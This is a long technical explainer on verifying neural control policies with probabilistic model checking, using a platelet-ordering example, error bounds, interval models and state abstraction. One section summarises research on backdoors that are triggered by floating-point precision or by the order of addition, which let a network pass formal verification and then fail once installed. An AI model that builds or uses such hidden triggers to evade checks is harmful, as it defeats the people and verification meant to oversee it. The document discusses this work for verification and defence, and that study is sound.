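Some deployed policies depend on earlier steps. A recurrent network carries numbers over from one step to the next, and many controllers average their last few readings. COOL-MC's chain gives each state a single action, so it can't represent this memory unless the state includes it. Suppose the shopkeeper waits on the first day of low stock and orders on the second. If the state records only "low", the check has to assign it either "order", which gives 2.1% within three steps, or "wait", which gives 10%. The true figure is 8.2%. Splitting "low" into "low since today" and "low since yesterday" fixes this. One extra bit like this at most doubles the number of states, but a recurrent network's internal numbers can take so many values that the same fix usually makes the chain far too large.

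Safety filters, often called shields, cause a different mismatch. They override actions that they class as unsafe. If a filter turned every "wait" in the "low" state into an order during training, the network may never have learned that waiting is bad, and its top choice there could be to wait. The shop's risk is 2.1% with the filter and 10% without it, and each figure is correct only for its own installation. COOL-MC's fallback rule is a small filter, and it is part of the policy that Gross checked. Ordering software at a bank might instead cut an oversized order down to the free space or send it to a planner.

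Păsăreanu and colleagues show how to include a filter in the check. They allowed TaxiNet's estimates to be arbitrarily wrong and computed which sequences of estimates still keep the aircraft safe. Some wrong estimates are harmless. For example, when the aircraft is well to the right of the line and pointing further right, three of the nine possible estimates are acceptable, and two of those are wrong. They then derived a seven-state monitor that tracks the estimates and aborts when a sequence becomes dangerous. Using PRISM, they confirmed that the system with the monitor never breaks the two rules. But the probability that the monitor has aborted approaches 1 as the horizon grows, more slowly for a more accurate network. The proof covers the aircraft only up to the abort, and its safety after that depends on whoever takes over.

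A network with new weights is a new policy, even if the change looks minor. Engineers often shrink a network by setting some weights to zero or storing them with fewer digits, and they retrain it as new data arrives. Disconnecting the input for the freshest stock zeroed 256 of the platelet network's roughly 140,000 weights, and the stockout probability rose more than elevenfold. In another test, Gross replaced every order of 14 units with an order of 6. This changed the action in 11.8% of the reachable states, but the stockout probability only moved from 0.029 to 0.0287. The effect can't be estimated from the size of the change, so the check has to run again. This is quick for a chain of this size. Gross and Spieker needed 146 seconds for one with 8,192 states.

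### Identical weights, different arithmetic

Because a computer rounds after every operation, the order in which it adds numbers can change the result. In 64-bit arithmetic, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, because 2⁵³ + 1 rounds back to 2⁵³, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Software that spreads a sum over many processor cores may add the terms in a different order on each run.

Neural network verifiers try to prove that a network's answer stays the same for every input close to a given one. Careful verifiers allow for rounding in their own calculations, so their bounds on the network's outputs hold when the network is computed in exact real arithmetic. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) call this theoretical soundness and distinguish it from practical soundness, which requires the bounds to hold for the outputs the network produces on the machine where it runs.

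To make the network that runs behave differently from the one that was checked, Szász and colleagues added a neuron to a classifier of handwritten digits. The neuron computes a sum such as 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which comes out as 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit. A few more neurons use that result to switch a backdoor on or off. The finished network classified 98.11% of test images correctly at one precision and 0.11% at the other, and the researchers could choose which precision triggered the failure.

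Three further networks detect the order of addition. They were run in eight environments, covering every combination of two software libraries, two types of processor and two batch sizes (the number of images processed together). With the PyTorch library on a graphics processor, one network scored 0.11% when it processed images one at a time and 98.11% when it processed them in batches of ten.

Szász and colleagues then ran eight verifiers, in ten configurations, on the first 100 test images. Every configuration missed the backdoor that depends on precision, which they had set to open at the precision the verifier did not use. Every configuration also missed the hardest of the order-dependent backdoors. All ten caught the easiest one. Four caught the one in between, which the researchers attribute to luck. None of the eight environments set off the hardest backdoor, but the researchers still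 count the miss against the verifiers because nobody can list every order of addition that a complex system might use.

An attacker designed these networks, so they show that such failures are possible, not that they are common. Ordinary networks can also be affected, but only where the verified property holds by a narrow margin. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) used trained networks without changing their weights. They dimmed an image until the verifier only just accepted it as robust, then made tiny random changes until one of PyTorch's implementations misclassified it. They searched separately for each implementation because rounding errors differ between them.

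COOL-MC avoids part of this problem because it queries the real network, taking the policy "exactly as is", in Gross and colleagues' words. Each action in the chain is therefore one that the software returned, rounding included. But the software ran in the checker's environment, which for the platelet study was a software container on a single AMD processor. A blood bank's server may use another precision, library or batch size. A platelet network with a backdoor like those of Szász and colleagues could pass the check and then order nothing once installed. A bank that buys its network from an outside supplier can't rule this out by checking it on a different machine.

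For an honestly trained network the risk is much smaller. Rounding can change the order only where the two highest outputs nearly tie, and a near tie usually means that the network rates both orders about equally. One changed order could still lead to stock levels outside the 5,209 states in the chain, and the check did not cover what happens from there. If the software varies from run to run, an analyst can find the states with near ties, allow both orders there and compute the maximum probability, so that the result holds whichever order is chosen. COOL-MC already accepts policies with several actions per state.

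### What to fix and record

For this one query, the checked policy amounts to a table with one order for each state in the chain where the bank makes a decision. If the installed system returns the same orders for those states, it produces the same chain, and the 2.9% applies to it within the model even if its weights differ. Replaying the table on the bank's own server is therefore a stronger test than comparing files, because it checks the arithmetic, the input scaling, the fallback rule and any filter together.

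The replay works only if the configuration then stays as it was. Whoever publishes the probability should record with it:

- the weights, and the code that prepares the inputs;
- whether the software samples or takes the top choice, and how it breaks ties;
- the treatment of unavailable orders, and any filter or monitor;
- anything that the policy carries over from one step to the next;
- the numerical precision, library versions, processor type and batch size;
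- the source of each input, its measured error rate and the conditions of the measurement.

A change to any of the first five items requires another replay, and a mismatch requires another check. If the policy samples its orders, the table has to list probabilities instead of single orders. If the software varies between runs, many replays are needed, and even these can only make a difference unlikely, not rule it out. The replay also starts from a state that somebody typed in, so it can't reveal a wrong stock count. To find one, staff have to compare the database with the shelf, and keep doing so after the policy goes live.

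## How errors in transition probabilities change the result

If the blood bank runs exactly the policy that Gross checked but the model's demand figures are slightly wrong, the possible error in the 2.9% depends on how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. The usual measure of this gap is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It equals half the sum of the absolute differences between the two probabilities of each outcome. In the three-state shop, an order placed in "low" leads to "good", "low" and "empty" with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If the true probabilities are 0.65, 0.2 and 0.15, the distance is 0.05.

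### A bound that holds for every model

Take the model's chain and the real system under the same policy, with the same states and the same starting point. Suppose that in every state their distributions for the next state are at most e apart. Then their probabilities of failing within H steps differ by at most

1 − (1 − e)^H,

which for small e is a little less than H × e.

The proof uses coupling, which means running the two systems side by side and letting them share their random draws as far as possible. While both are in the same state, the proof takes the smaller of their two probabilities for each possible next state and adds these up. The sum is one minus the distance, so it is at least 1 − e. With probability equal to this sum, both systems move to the same next state, drawn in proportion to these smaller probabilities. Otherwise, each system's next state is drawn separately from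 what remains of its own distribution. Each system still follows its own transition probabilities, so its probability of failure is unchanged. The two stay together for all H steps with probability at least (1 − e)^H. One can fail without the other only after they separate, so the probability of that is at most 1 − (1 − e)^H.

Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, proved a more general version for models whose states correspond only approximately. It applies to any event that can be determined from a record of H steps, such as stock staying above 5 units until it hits zero. They also showed that no smaller bound holds in general. For example, if the model has a safe state with no exit, and the corresponding real state leads to failure with probability e at each step, the two probabilities of failure within H steps differ by exactly 1 −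 (1 − e)^H.

### The bound applied to the platelet policy

For the platelet policy, H is 100, not 200, because the model and the bank can diverge only when demand arrives, which happens once a day. If the model's demand distribution is within 0.001 of the true one every day, the bound is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.095. The true stockout probability could then be as high as about 12.4%.

On a day with a demand rate of 5 units, an error of 0.001 corresponds to a mistake of only about 0.006 units in the rate, or roughly 0.1%. A 10% mistake is more realistic, since that is the typical error of an average over 20 Tuesdays. The distance between Poisson distributions with rates 5 and 5.5 is about 0.087. With an error of that size every day, the bound is 0.9999, which allows any stockout probability from 0 to 1. Even if only the Tuesday and Thursday rates were wrong, about 29 of the 100 days, the bound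 would be 0.93.

The bound also limits how easy the error is to detect. Suppose a fair coin decides whether an observer sees a record from the model or from the real system. Bian and Abate show that the observer's best guess about which one it came from is right with probability one half plus half the distance between the two distributions of records. For a daily error of 0.001, that probability is at most 54.8% after 100 days. A bank's true risk could therefore be several times the computed risk, with almost no sign of it in three months of records.

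The bound is so loose for the platelet policy because, once the two systems differ, the proof treats them as if one blood bank had run out and the other never would. In practice, one extra unit of demand on Tuesday leaves their stocks one unit apart, the policy may adjust its next order, and all the platelets concerned are gone within five days. Total variation distance also does not measure how harmful an error is, so moving some probability from a demand of 4 units to 5 counts as much as moving it from 4 to 20.

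In the shop example, with e = 0.05 and three steps, the bound is 0.143, so the 2.1% risk could be as high as 16.4%. A shop within those limits can have a risk of 16.3%, but in that shop the shelf goes straight from "good" to "empty" with probability 0.05, a transition with probability zero in the model. If only the row for ordering is wrong, and its true values are 0.65, 0.2 and 0.15, the risk is 3.2%.

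### Checking again with different rates

An analyst who knows which numbers are doubtful can change them and run the checker again. This takes little compute for the platelet policy because any positive demand rate gives every demand from 0 to 20 a positive probability, so the policy always reaches the same 5,209 states. The analyst only has to update the probabilities on the 41,987 transitions, without querying the network again. Gross suggests repeating the check with different rates for seasonal changes or a pandemic but does not report doing so.

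The effect on a single day can be calculated by hand. On a Wednesday that starts with 13 units in stock, the model gives a 3.4% probability that demand exceeds the stock. If the Wednesday rate is 10% higher than the model's, the probability is 6.4%, and if it is 10% lower, 1.6%. The coupling bound for the higher rate would only put the probability below about 14.4%, and it wouldn't show the direction of the change. Repeating the calculation for each weekday over the full 100 days would identify the rates worth measuring more carefully.

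A sweep tests only the alternatives someone includes. If every version assumes that daily demand is Poisson and independent from day to day, the sweep gives no information about a week in which one large accident raises demand for several days.

### Why a query without a horizon can jump

The coupling bound approaches 1 as the number of steps grows, however small e is. For queries without a horizon, the true answer can change just as much. Suppose that in the model, the system starts in a safe state and never leaves it, so its failure probability is 0. If the real system moves from that state to a failed one with probability 1 in 10,000 per step, it fails with probability of about 2% within 200 steps, 63% within 10,000 steps, and 1 in the long run. Chatterjee (2011), in *Robustness of Structurally Equivalent Concurrent Parity Games*, uses a two-state chain of this kind to show that the long-run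 answers differ by 1 as long as the exit exists, no matter how small the error in the transition probabilities is.

A computed failure probability of 0 without a step limit therefore depends on some transitions having probability exactly zero, which observation cannot establish. One example is the collision probability of 0.0 that Gross and Spieker found for the top-choice policy in the wall-climbing game. The platelet figure of 400 million expected steps until the first order of 19 units also depends on such zeros. If the real bank had another route to such an order with a probability of 1 in 100 million per step, the expected time would fall to about 80 million steps.

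Long-run results behave better if the model and the real system have the same set of possible transitions and differ only in how likely these are. Chatterjee calls such models structurally equivalent and proves that their long-run probabilities converge as the transition probabilities do. The argument uses the fact that a long-run probability is a fraction whose top and bottom are sums of products of transition probabilities. For the pump, where a break is three times as likely as retirement, the fraction is 3/(3 + 1). In a chain with n states, each product has at most n factors. If every transition probability is right to within a factor of 1 + r, the top and the bottom each change by at most a factor of (1 + r)^n, and the result changes by at most

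(1 + r)^(2n) − 1.

The value of r is roughly the largest absolute error divided by the smallest positive transition probability, so rare transitions need the most accurate estimates.

This bound, too, is usually much larger than the actual change. The pump has three states, and if its transition probabilities are right to within a factor of 1.1, the bound on the change in the answer is 0.77, although the true answer can only lie between about 0.71 and 0.78. For a chain with 5,209 states, the bound guarantees the answer to within one percentage point only if every transition probability is right to about one part in a million.

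The effect of these errors must depend partly on the number of states, as Chatterjee shows with a random walk. A counter starts in the middle of a line and moves one place left or right until it reaches an end. With even odds, it finishes on the right half the time. If the odds are really 51 to 49 in favour of the right, it finishes there 55% of the time on a line 10 steps long and 88% of the time on a line 100 steps long, because the same bias applies to many more moves.

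Chatterjee argues that structural equivalence is often a realistic assumption, because designers usually know which variables can change in a given state and are unsure only about how often they change. The argument seems right for stock on a shelf, which can't grow without a delivery. It is less convincing for events outside the bank that nobody thought to model.

### Checking a whole set of models

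An analyst can give the checker a range of transition probabilities instead of a single set and have it compute the lowest and highest failure probability. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026) defines the general form, a robust MDP, which has a set of possible next-state distributions for each state and action. Interval MDPs are the special case with one range per transition.

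The checker computes the worst case within the same recursion that it uses for a single model, though the literature describes this case as the choice of an opponent called "nature" or "the adversary". At each step and in each state, the checker ranks the possible next states by how likely failure is from there. It gives every next state its lowest allowed probability, then assigns the remaining probability to the most dangerous states first, up to their upper limits. For the lower bound on the failure probability, it starts with the safest states.

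Suppose each nonzero probability in the shop could be wrong by 0.05 either way. In the worst case, the ordering row is 0.65, 0.2 and 0.15, and "good" moves to "low" with probability 0.15. The chance of an empty shelf within three steps then lies between 0.5% and 4.6%. This range is much narrower than the coupling bound's 0 to 16.4%, mainly because the probability of moving directly from "good" to "empty" stays zero.

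Formal definitions differ on how freely nature can choose the transition probabilities. In *Adversarial Robustness Verification and Attack Synthesis in Stochastic Systems* (2021), nature picks one chain from the set at the start and keeps it. In *Formal Verification of Unknown Stochastic Systems via Non-parametric Estimation* (2024), nature's choice can depend on the whole path so far, so the same state can have different probabilities on each visit. Interval models also let nature choose separately in every state. This condition is called rectangularity, and *Data-Driven Strategy Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Nonlinear Disturbances* (2024) includes it in its definition. The recursion finds the worst distribution for one state at a time, so it relies on rectangularity.

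An interval model lets transition probabilities vary independently in each state, which can make the computed range much wider than the real uncertainty. Suppose a shop's demand is high with the same probability p every day, and the owner knows only that p lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The shop runs out if demand is low on Monday, so that it skips its order, and high on Tuesday. The probability of that is (1 − p) × p, which lies between 24% and 25%. In an interval model, Monday and Tuesday are different states, so the model allows p = 0.4 on Monday and p = 0.6 on Tuesday. The worst case is then 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, and the best case, with the two values swapped, is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%.

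An interval version of the platelet model would have the same problem. The worst case could combine low demand from Monday to Friday, when the shelf stays well stocked and the network orders little, with high demand at the weekend, when the bank can't order. A Tuesday rate that is 10% too low in the model would not produce this pattern. The analyst could instead treat each weekday's rate as a single unknown number. This gives a narrower range, but the simple recursion no longer works because the choices in different states depend on each other. A sweep over a few values of each rate approximates this calculation.

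The range of safety probabilities computed from an interval model is valid whenever the true transition probabilities lie inside the given intervals, because the computation covers every model the intervals allow. It remains valid if the true probabilities drift from week to week within the intervals, a case that a sweep over fixed rates does not cover. The guarantee is lost if a true probability lies outside its interval, and intervals estimated from samples can miss the true values with some probability.

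For queries without a horizon, no range should include both zero and positive probabilities. *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) uses a condition called constant support, under which transition probabilities can vary but no transition can be added or removed. If the probability of leaving the safe state ranges from 0 to 0.0001, the exit may or may not exist, and the long-run failure probability can be anything from 0 to 1.

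### Carrying a proof over to the real system

A result about one model can sometimes be transferred to a nearby model without recomputing it. *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (Akshay, Bansal and Mahla, 2026) studies when this works for one property, that a fixed policy eventually reaches a target with probability 1, such as a robot returning to its charging dock. The analyst does not know the transition probabilities and can only try an action in a state and observe the next state.

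The proof is a certificate that assigns every state a nonnegative number. Outside the target, this number must fall by at least some fixed amount per step on average. Since it can't fall below zero, the robot must reach the target. One such number is the expected number of steps to the target, which falls by exactly 1 per step on average.

Akshay and colleagues first prove that samples alone are not enough. A robot that leaves a corridor with probability 1 in 10,000 per step behaves exactly like one that is stuck there forever, until it leaves. Seeing it leave with 95% probability takes about 30,000 steps, and an analyst who doesn't know the exit probability can't tell how many steps are enough. Akshay and colleagues therefore assume a known lower limit on every nonzero transition probability.

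With that limit, the analyst can estimate a model from samples, compute the certificate on it and carry it over to the real system. Let η be the total error of the estimated model, which is the sum of the absolute errors over every state, action and next state. Let B be the largest number in the certificate, here the longest expected time to the target. The certificate is valid for the real system if

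η < 1/B.

The certificate's expected value after one step differs between the two systems by at most Bη. If Bη < 1, the certificate still falls by at least 1 − Bη per step on average in the real system. This condition also rules out the jump described above. A state that the robot leaves with probability p per step takes 1/p steps to leave on average, so B is at least 1/p. An error smaller than 1/B is therefore smaller than p, so it cannot reduce the probability of leaving to zero.

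B is unknown until there is a model. Akshay and colleagues derive a guarantee from the lower limit alone, but it requires a very small η. If the smallest nonzero probability is 0.1 and the shortest route to the target takes at most five steps, η must be below about 6 × 10⁻⁸.

They tested the condition on seven small benchmarks. For each one, they computed the certificate on the estimated model, changed the transition probabilities to obtain a "true" system, and calculated how much the safety probability actually falls in that system's worst state.

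| Benchmark | η | B | Guaranteed fall, 1 − Bη | Smallest actual fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle, all forward probabilities 0.01 | 0.0167 | 200 | −2.333 | 0.500 |
| Cycle with one rare transition | 0.020 | 82.5 | −0.650 | 0.783 |
| Cycle, forward probabilities 0.1 | 0.020 | 20 | 0.600 | 0.933 |
| Five states without loops back | 0.010 | 3.132 | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| 3 × 3 grid | 0.010 | 5.001 | 0.950 | 0.998 |
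| Six-state chain | 0.010 | 15.695 | 0.843 | 0.997 |
| 100 states | 0.010 | 10,666.7 | −105.667 | 0.958 |

The condition fails on three of the seven systems. Those three contain rare transitions that make B large, and in the 100-state model a single rare transition causes this. The certificate was still valid on all seven true systems, which Akshay and colleagues take as evidence that the condition is conservative.

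Each row tests only one way of changing the probabilities, though, and in the first benchmark an error of the same size in a different place would invalidate the certificate. Moving about 0.0083 of probability from the target to the state 200 steps away raises the average by 1.67, which exceeds the certificate's margin of 1. The robot would still arrive eventually, because the exit is still open, but this certificate would no longer prove it.

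Part of the conservatism comes from the proof. Probability added to one next state must come from another, so the average can shift by at most half of B × η. The condition η < 2/B is therefore enough. The cycle with one rare transition meets this weaker condition, since half of 82.5 × 0.020 is 0.825, but the other two do not. The total η also sums errors over every state and action, whereas the proof needs only the error in one state at a time, under the action the policy takes there. In a model with 100 states, this can make a large difference.

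## Discretisation and abstraction of the state space

A model checker needs a finite list of states. A blood bank's stock has too many possible combinations to list pool by pool, and an angle or a speed can take infinitely many values, so the analyst has to group real situations into a manageable number of model states. The analyst can round or cluster them for convenience, as other researchers did with the patients in the sepsis model. Each group then gets a single set of transition probabilities, and the analyst checks the grouped model as if it were the system. Alternatively, the analyst can use a sound abstraction, which keeps every possibility that any member of a group has. The checker then returns a range that provably contains the finer model's value, or at least an upper bound on it.

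### Merging two states

Suppose a system in state A never fails in the next step, and a system in state B fails with probability 0.2. The records contain nine visits to A for every visit to B. An analyst who merges A and B and estimates one failure probability from these records gets 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. With more records of the same kind, the estimate would stay near 0.02.

This figure holds for a policy that reaches A and B in the same proportions as the records. A policy that always ends up in B has a risk of 0.2, ten times as high. Training can produce such a policy. If one action always leads to A and another with a higher reward always leads to B, the two look equally safe in the merged model, so a policy trained on that model will pick the one with the higher reward.

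The sound version gives the merged state a range from 0 to 0.2, which is less precise than 0.02 but correct for every policy. If the range is too wide to be useful, the analyst can split the group. In this example, a single split recovers the exact values.

Merging also breaks the Markov property, because the next step no longer depends only on the current model state. Suppose a system starts in A with probability 0.9 and in B with probability 0.1, and stays where it is until it fails. Its true probability of failing within 200 steps is almost exactly 10%, because only a system in B can fail. The merged chain applies a 2% risk at every step, which gives a failure probability of 98%. The starting proportions are correct but soon go out of date, because a system that has survived 20 steps is almost certainly in A, and its risk at the next step is about 0.03%. The sound version allows any probability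 from 0 to nearly 1 over 200 steps, a range that includes the true 10% but is nearly uninformative until the analyst splits the group.

The error can also go the other way. A fresh pool of platelets expires after exactly five days. A model that records only that a pool is in stock, and not its age, might give each pool a 20% chance of expiring each day. A fresh pool would then have a 49% chance of expiring within three days in the model, when the true chance is 0, and a 67% chance within five days, when the true chance is 100%.

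Grouping states is harmless if, under each action, all members of a group have the same probability of moving to each of the other groups. Grouping stock states that have the same total but different ages fails this test. In *Simulation to Discover Structure in Optimal Dynamic Control Policies*, Haijema, Hendrix and colleagues (2012) list ten stock states for a Wednesday morning, each with 14 products in total. The optimal order is 3 if one product is on its last day and 7 if six are. Gross's model avoids this problem by keeping a separate count for each age.

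### Four platelet pools to a unit

Gross's model counts stock and demand in units of four pools to reduce computation. In *Simulation and OR (Operations Research) in Combination for Practical Optimization*, van Dijk, van der Sluis and colleagues (2005) estimate that one week of the optimisation for a Dutch regional blood bank takes about 10¹⁴ calculations in single pools, so they grouped the pools in fours. They used the coarse model to find out what a good ordering policy looks like, then tuned a simple rule for the full-sized problem by simulation, so the coarse model did not have to give the right risk. Gross reads a probability directly from a model of this kind, so errors from the grouping directly affect the result.

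Gross models Tuesday demand, which averages 20 pools, as a Poisson distribution with a rate of 5 units of four pools each. If demand in single pools is Poisson, its variance is also 20, so the variance in units is 20/4² = 1.25. The model's distribution has a variance of 5, four times as much. Gross's paper does not discuss this difference, which follows from its published rates.

If demand for single pools is Poisson, the model contains too many very busy days, which probably raises the stockout probability. The effect could be large at weekends, when demand also averages 20 pools and the bank can't order. For example, a hypothetical bank starts every Saturday with 13 units, or 52 pools, none of them about to expire. Under the model's demand, its shelf is empty by Monday with probability 0.2%. Over the 14 weekends in 100 days, that adds up to 2.8%, close to the 2.9% for the trained policy.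 With Poisson demand for single pools, the probability over the same weekends would be about 1 in 40 million.

The real risk is unlikely to be that low, because real demand is probably more variable than Poisson. One patient may need several pools, and one accident may bring in several patients. The original platelet study by Haijema and colleagues describes demand as "highly variable and uncertain", and van Dijk and colleagues write that about half of it remains unpredictable from week to week, even allowing for planned surgery. The model's variance is right if the variance of daily demand in pools is four times the mean, as it would be if requests arrived independently and each was for exactly four pools. The model probably overstates the stockout risk if the ratio is lower and understates it if the ratio is higher. A blood bank can calculate the ratio from its own records. One year of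 Tuesday records gives the variance to within roughly 20%, enough to distinguish a ratio of 1 from a ratio of 4.

Rechecking the policy with the smaller variance would take as little computation as checking it with different demand rates. The analyst would calculate the Poisson probabilities for single pools, round each demand to the nearest unit, and assign the resulting probabilities to the existing transitions.

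The cut-off at 20 units pushes the result the other way, because it removes the busiest days. Gross lists it as a limitation that "slightly distorts the tail" of demand. On a Wednesday, demand drawn from a full Poisson distribution with a rate of 8 exceeds 20 units about once in 10,600 weeks. Over 100 days, the probability that any day's demand exceeds 20 units is about 0.15%. By the coupling argument, the cut-off therefore changes the 2.9% stockout probability by at most 0.15 percentage points, if the Poisson rates are right. This bound doesn't support the best possible policy's figure of 3.14 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is millions of times smaller than the probability that the cut-off removes.

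A third choice is the limit of 30 units on total stock. Haijema and colleagues treat such limits as artificial and suggest simulating the finished policy to check that it doesn't run into them. Gross's 1.05% probability of a full shelf suggests this policy rarely does. But the limit can also block orders when the shelf is far from full. With 15 units in stock, an order of 20 doesn't fit, so the fallback rule applies and the bank orders nothing. A complete check would also count how often that happens.

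### Guaranteed bounds for neural policies

The platelet model starts from whole numbers, but the angle and speed of a pendulum vary continuously, so no finite model reproduces them exactly. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020) introduced MOSAIC, which gives an upper bound on the failure probability of a neural policy in a system with continuous states. In the paper's tests, the policy always takes its top-ranked action, but a fault makes each action run twice with probability 0.2.

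From a single starting state, only finitely many outcomes are possible within a few steps, so a model checker could solve the problem directly. Bacci and Parker designed MOSAIC to give a bound for a whole region, which contains infinitely many starting states.

1. Start with a box of states, which is a range of values for each variable.
2. Calculate bounds on the network's outputs over the box. If they show that the network picks the same action everywhere in the box, keep it whole. Otherwise, cut it in half and repeat with each half.
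3. For each piece, and for each way the action can turn out, calculate a new box that contains every state that could come next.
4. Treat the new box as a failure if it contains even one failed state. Otherwise, continue from it until the time limit.
5. Let the model checker choose among the pieces of each box, and compute the highest failure probability that any series of choices gives.

Dividing the state space into boxes gives an MDP whose nondeterministic choices represent the system's possible positions within a box, not the policy's decisions. One of these choices always matches the real position, so the maximum failure probability over all choices is at least the true failure probability.

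Bacci and Parker tested MOSAIC over seven steps on the pendulum and on a cart that balances a pole. The pendulum's MDP had up to about 160,000 states, which grew to 225,000 after refinement, and took about 50 minutes. The cart's had up to about 75,000 states and took about 30 minutes. Refinement splits the starting regions with high bounds and rebuilds the model from the smaller pieces. After 50 rounds of refinement, larger parts of the pendulum's starting region had a bound of zero.

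A policy that samples its actions creates a further problem, because it may give an action different probabilities at two states in the same region. In 2022, Bacci and Parker replaced each probability with a range, which turns the abstraction into an interval MDP. They find the range by solving an optimisation problem for the highest and lowest output the network can give each action anywhere in the region. Combining an action's highest output with the lowest outputs of the others gives its highest possible probability. If the range is wider than a chosen limit, they sample the network at 1,000 points in the region, split the region where the sampled probabilities separate best, and try again.

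One step of the proof printed in the 2022 paper lets the environment take the upper end of every probability range at once, but those upper ends can add up to more than 1. The theorem still holds, because the policy's true probabilities also lie inside the ranges and the argument works when they are used instead.

Bacci and Parker's cruise-control test shows how much the bound depends on the abstraction. A policy controls a car that must not run into the car ahead within seven steps. They varied the shape of the regions and the widest range they accepted. They also tried saving time by merging each new region into an earlier one that already contained it. The upper bounds on the collision probability were:

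| Shape of regions | Limit 0.33, merging | Limit 0.33, no merging | Limit 0.5, merging | Limit 0.5, no merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangles | 0.084 | 0.040 | 0.62 | 0.17 |
| Octagons | 0.078 | 0.031 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| General polyhedra | 0.47 | 0.038 | 0.53 | 0.16 |

Each of these is a valid upper bound for the same problem, so the lowest, 0.031, is the best. It took 152 minutes to compute, compared with 29 minutes for the bound of 0.62. A high bound may therefore reflect a coarse abstraction more than a dangerous policy. In another test, with a bouncing ball, the bound was 0.63 with rectangles and 0 with octagons, and each took about half an hour to compute. The theorem gives no useful lower bound, so a high upper bound doesn't show whether the policy is unsafe. Running the policy from a few starting states in the region would help, because any failure found that way is real within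 the model.

Bounds of this kind usually loosen as the horizon grows, because each new region has to cover all of the previous one's successors and some space around them. For example, if the system's motion turns a square region by 45 degrees, the smallest upright square that contains it has sides 1.41 times as long. After seven such steps, the sides are 11 times as long. Octagons have diagonal edges, so they fit a turned region better. With a three-hour time limit, Bacci and Parker could typically check at most 20 steps for the ball, 7 for the cars and 6 for a pendulum, while the platelet query covers 200 steps.

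### Newer methods

*Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes two ways to build an interval MDP that approximates a continuous system. The first estimates ranges for the transition probabilities from sampled trajectories, and these ranges are correct only with a stated probability. With enough samples, every transition has either a probability of exactly zero or a range that excludes zero, a condition that keeps long-run results from changing abruptly. The second uses a known limit on how quickly the system's response changes between neighbouring states. It enlarges the regions as a precaution, so it can add transitions that appear in no sample, with ranges that start at zero.

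Much recent work on neural policies avoids long horizons. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, sort current tools by whether they check one decision or a whole run, and only three of the tools in their table check whole runs. Checking one decision means proving, for instance, that a robot never drives forward with an obstacle directly ahead. For the platelet policy, it could mean proving that the network always orders some platelets on a Friday when fewer than 5 units are in stock. Such a proof needs no model of demand, so errors in the demand rates can't affect it, but it doesn't give the probability of a stockout. Marzari and colleagues point out that a policy can pass such a check at every step and still become unsafe as small errors build up.

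Policies with memory are even harder to abstract. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises methods that group a recurrent network's internal values into a finite set of states, because the number of groups grows exponentially with the number of values. Splitting each of 64 values into just two ranges gives 2⁶⁴, or about 18 billion billion, groups.

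### The equations behind the bound

A bound like Bacci and Parker's accounts for the error from grouping states, so it holds for the equations that describe the continuous system. Both of their papers assume that these equations are known and that the system follows them exactly, apart from faults or the policy's own sampling. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), a survey, calls the assumption that a discrete abstraction can faithfully represent an environment "burdensome and unrealistic in most cases". A sound abstraction requires a slightly weaker assumption because it only has to cover the continuous equations, but those equations still have to describe the real system.

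An analyst can allow for error in the equations. The proof needs only that each new region contains the true next state, so if measurements show that the equations are right to within some margin, enlarging every region by that margin makes the bound hold for the real system too. But larger regions loosen the bound at every step, which matters for methods that already work poorly beyond 20 steps.

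The margin doesn't account for events that the equations leave out. In the cruise-control test, the car ahead always drives at 28 metres per second, so the bound of 0.031 does not cover a lead car that brakes. The bound also depends on the short horizon. The policy's car can start 3 metres behind at 32 metres per second, and it can slow by at most 1 metre per second each second. It would need a gap of 8 metres to slow to the lead car's speed, so it hits the car ahead after about 0.8 seconds whatever the policy does. The bound can be as low as 0.031 only if the seven steps end before then.

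## Environment models estimated from data

The transition probabilities for systems such as a hospital's platelet supply or a patient's response to a drug have to be estimated from records, because no one can write down their equations as Bacci and Parker could for a moving car. The simplest estimate is the fraction of times that an action taken in one state led to another. If the shopkeeper ordered 1,060 times when stock was low, and the shelf was empty afterwards 106 times, the estimated probability of that transition is 0.1. Another 1,060 orders would give a slightly different fraction, so a check that relies on the estimate has to allow for this variation.

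### From counts to a failure bound

A confidence interval is a range around the estimate, computed by a procedure that captures the true value in a stated share of repeated samples. Hoeffding's inequality gives one that works whatever the true probability is. It amounts to Okamoto's bound on the number of test runs, solved for the margin of error c:

c = √( ln(2/α) / (2n) ),

where n is the number of observations and α the allowed chance of error. The Clopper–Pearson method uses the exact distribution of the count instead, and according to *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) its intervals are typically tighter.

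The check is valid only if the intervals for all of the model's transitions contain the true probabilities at once. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026) describes a standard solution, dividing the total allowed error probability by the number of transitions. The intervals widen slowly as transitions are added, because their width depends on the allowed error probability only through a logarithm. At an overall confidence of 95% and with the same number of samples per transition, a model with 5,000 transitions has Hoeffding intervals only about one and a half times as wide as a model with five.

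The shop has five transitions, so each gets an error allowance of 1%. With 1,060 observations from each of the two states, c is 0.05. If the observed fractions match the original model, this gives the interval MDP from the earlier example, where the chance of an empty shelf within three steps was between 0.5% and 4.6%. Clopper–Pearson intervals from the same records narrow this range to about 1.3% to 3.3%.

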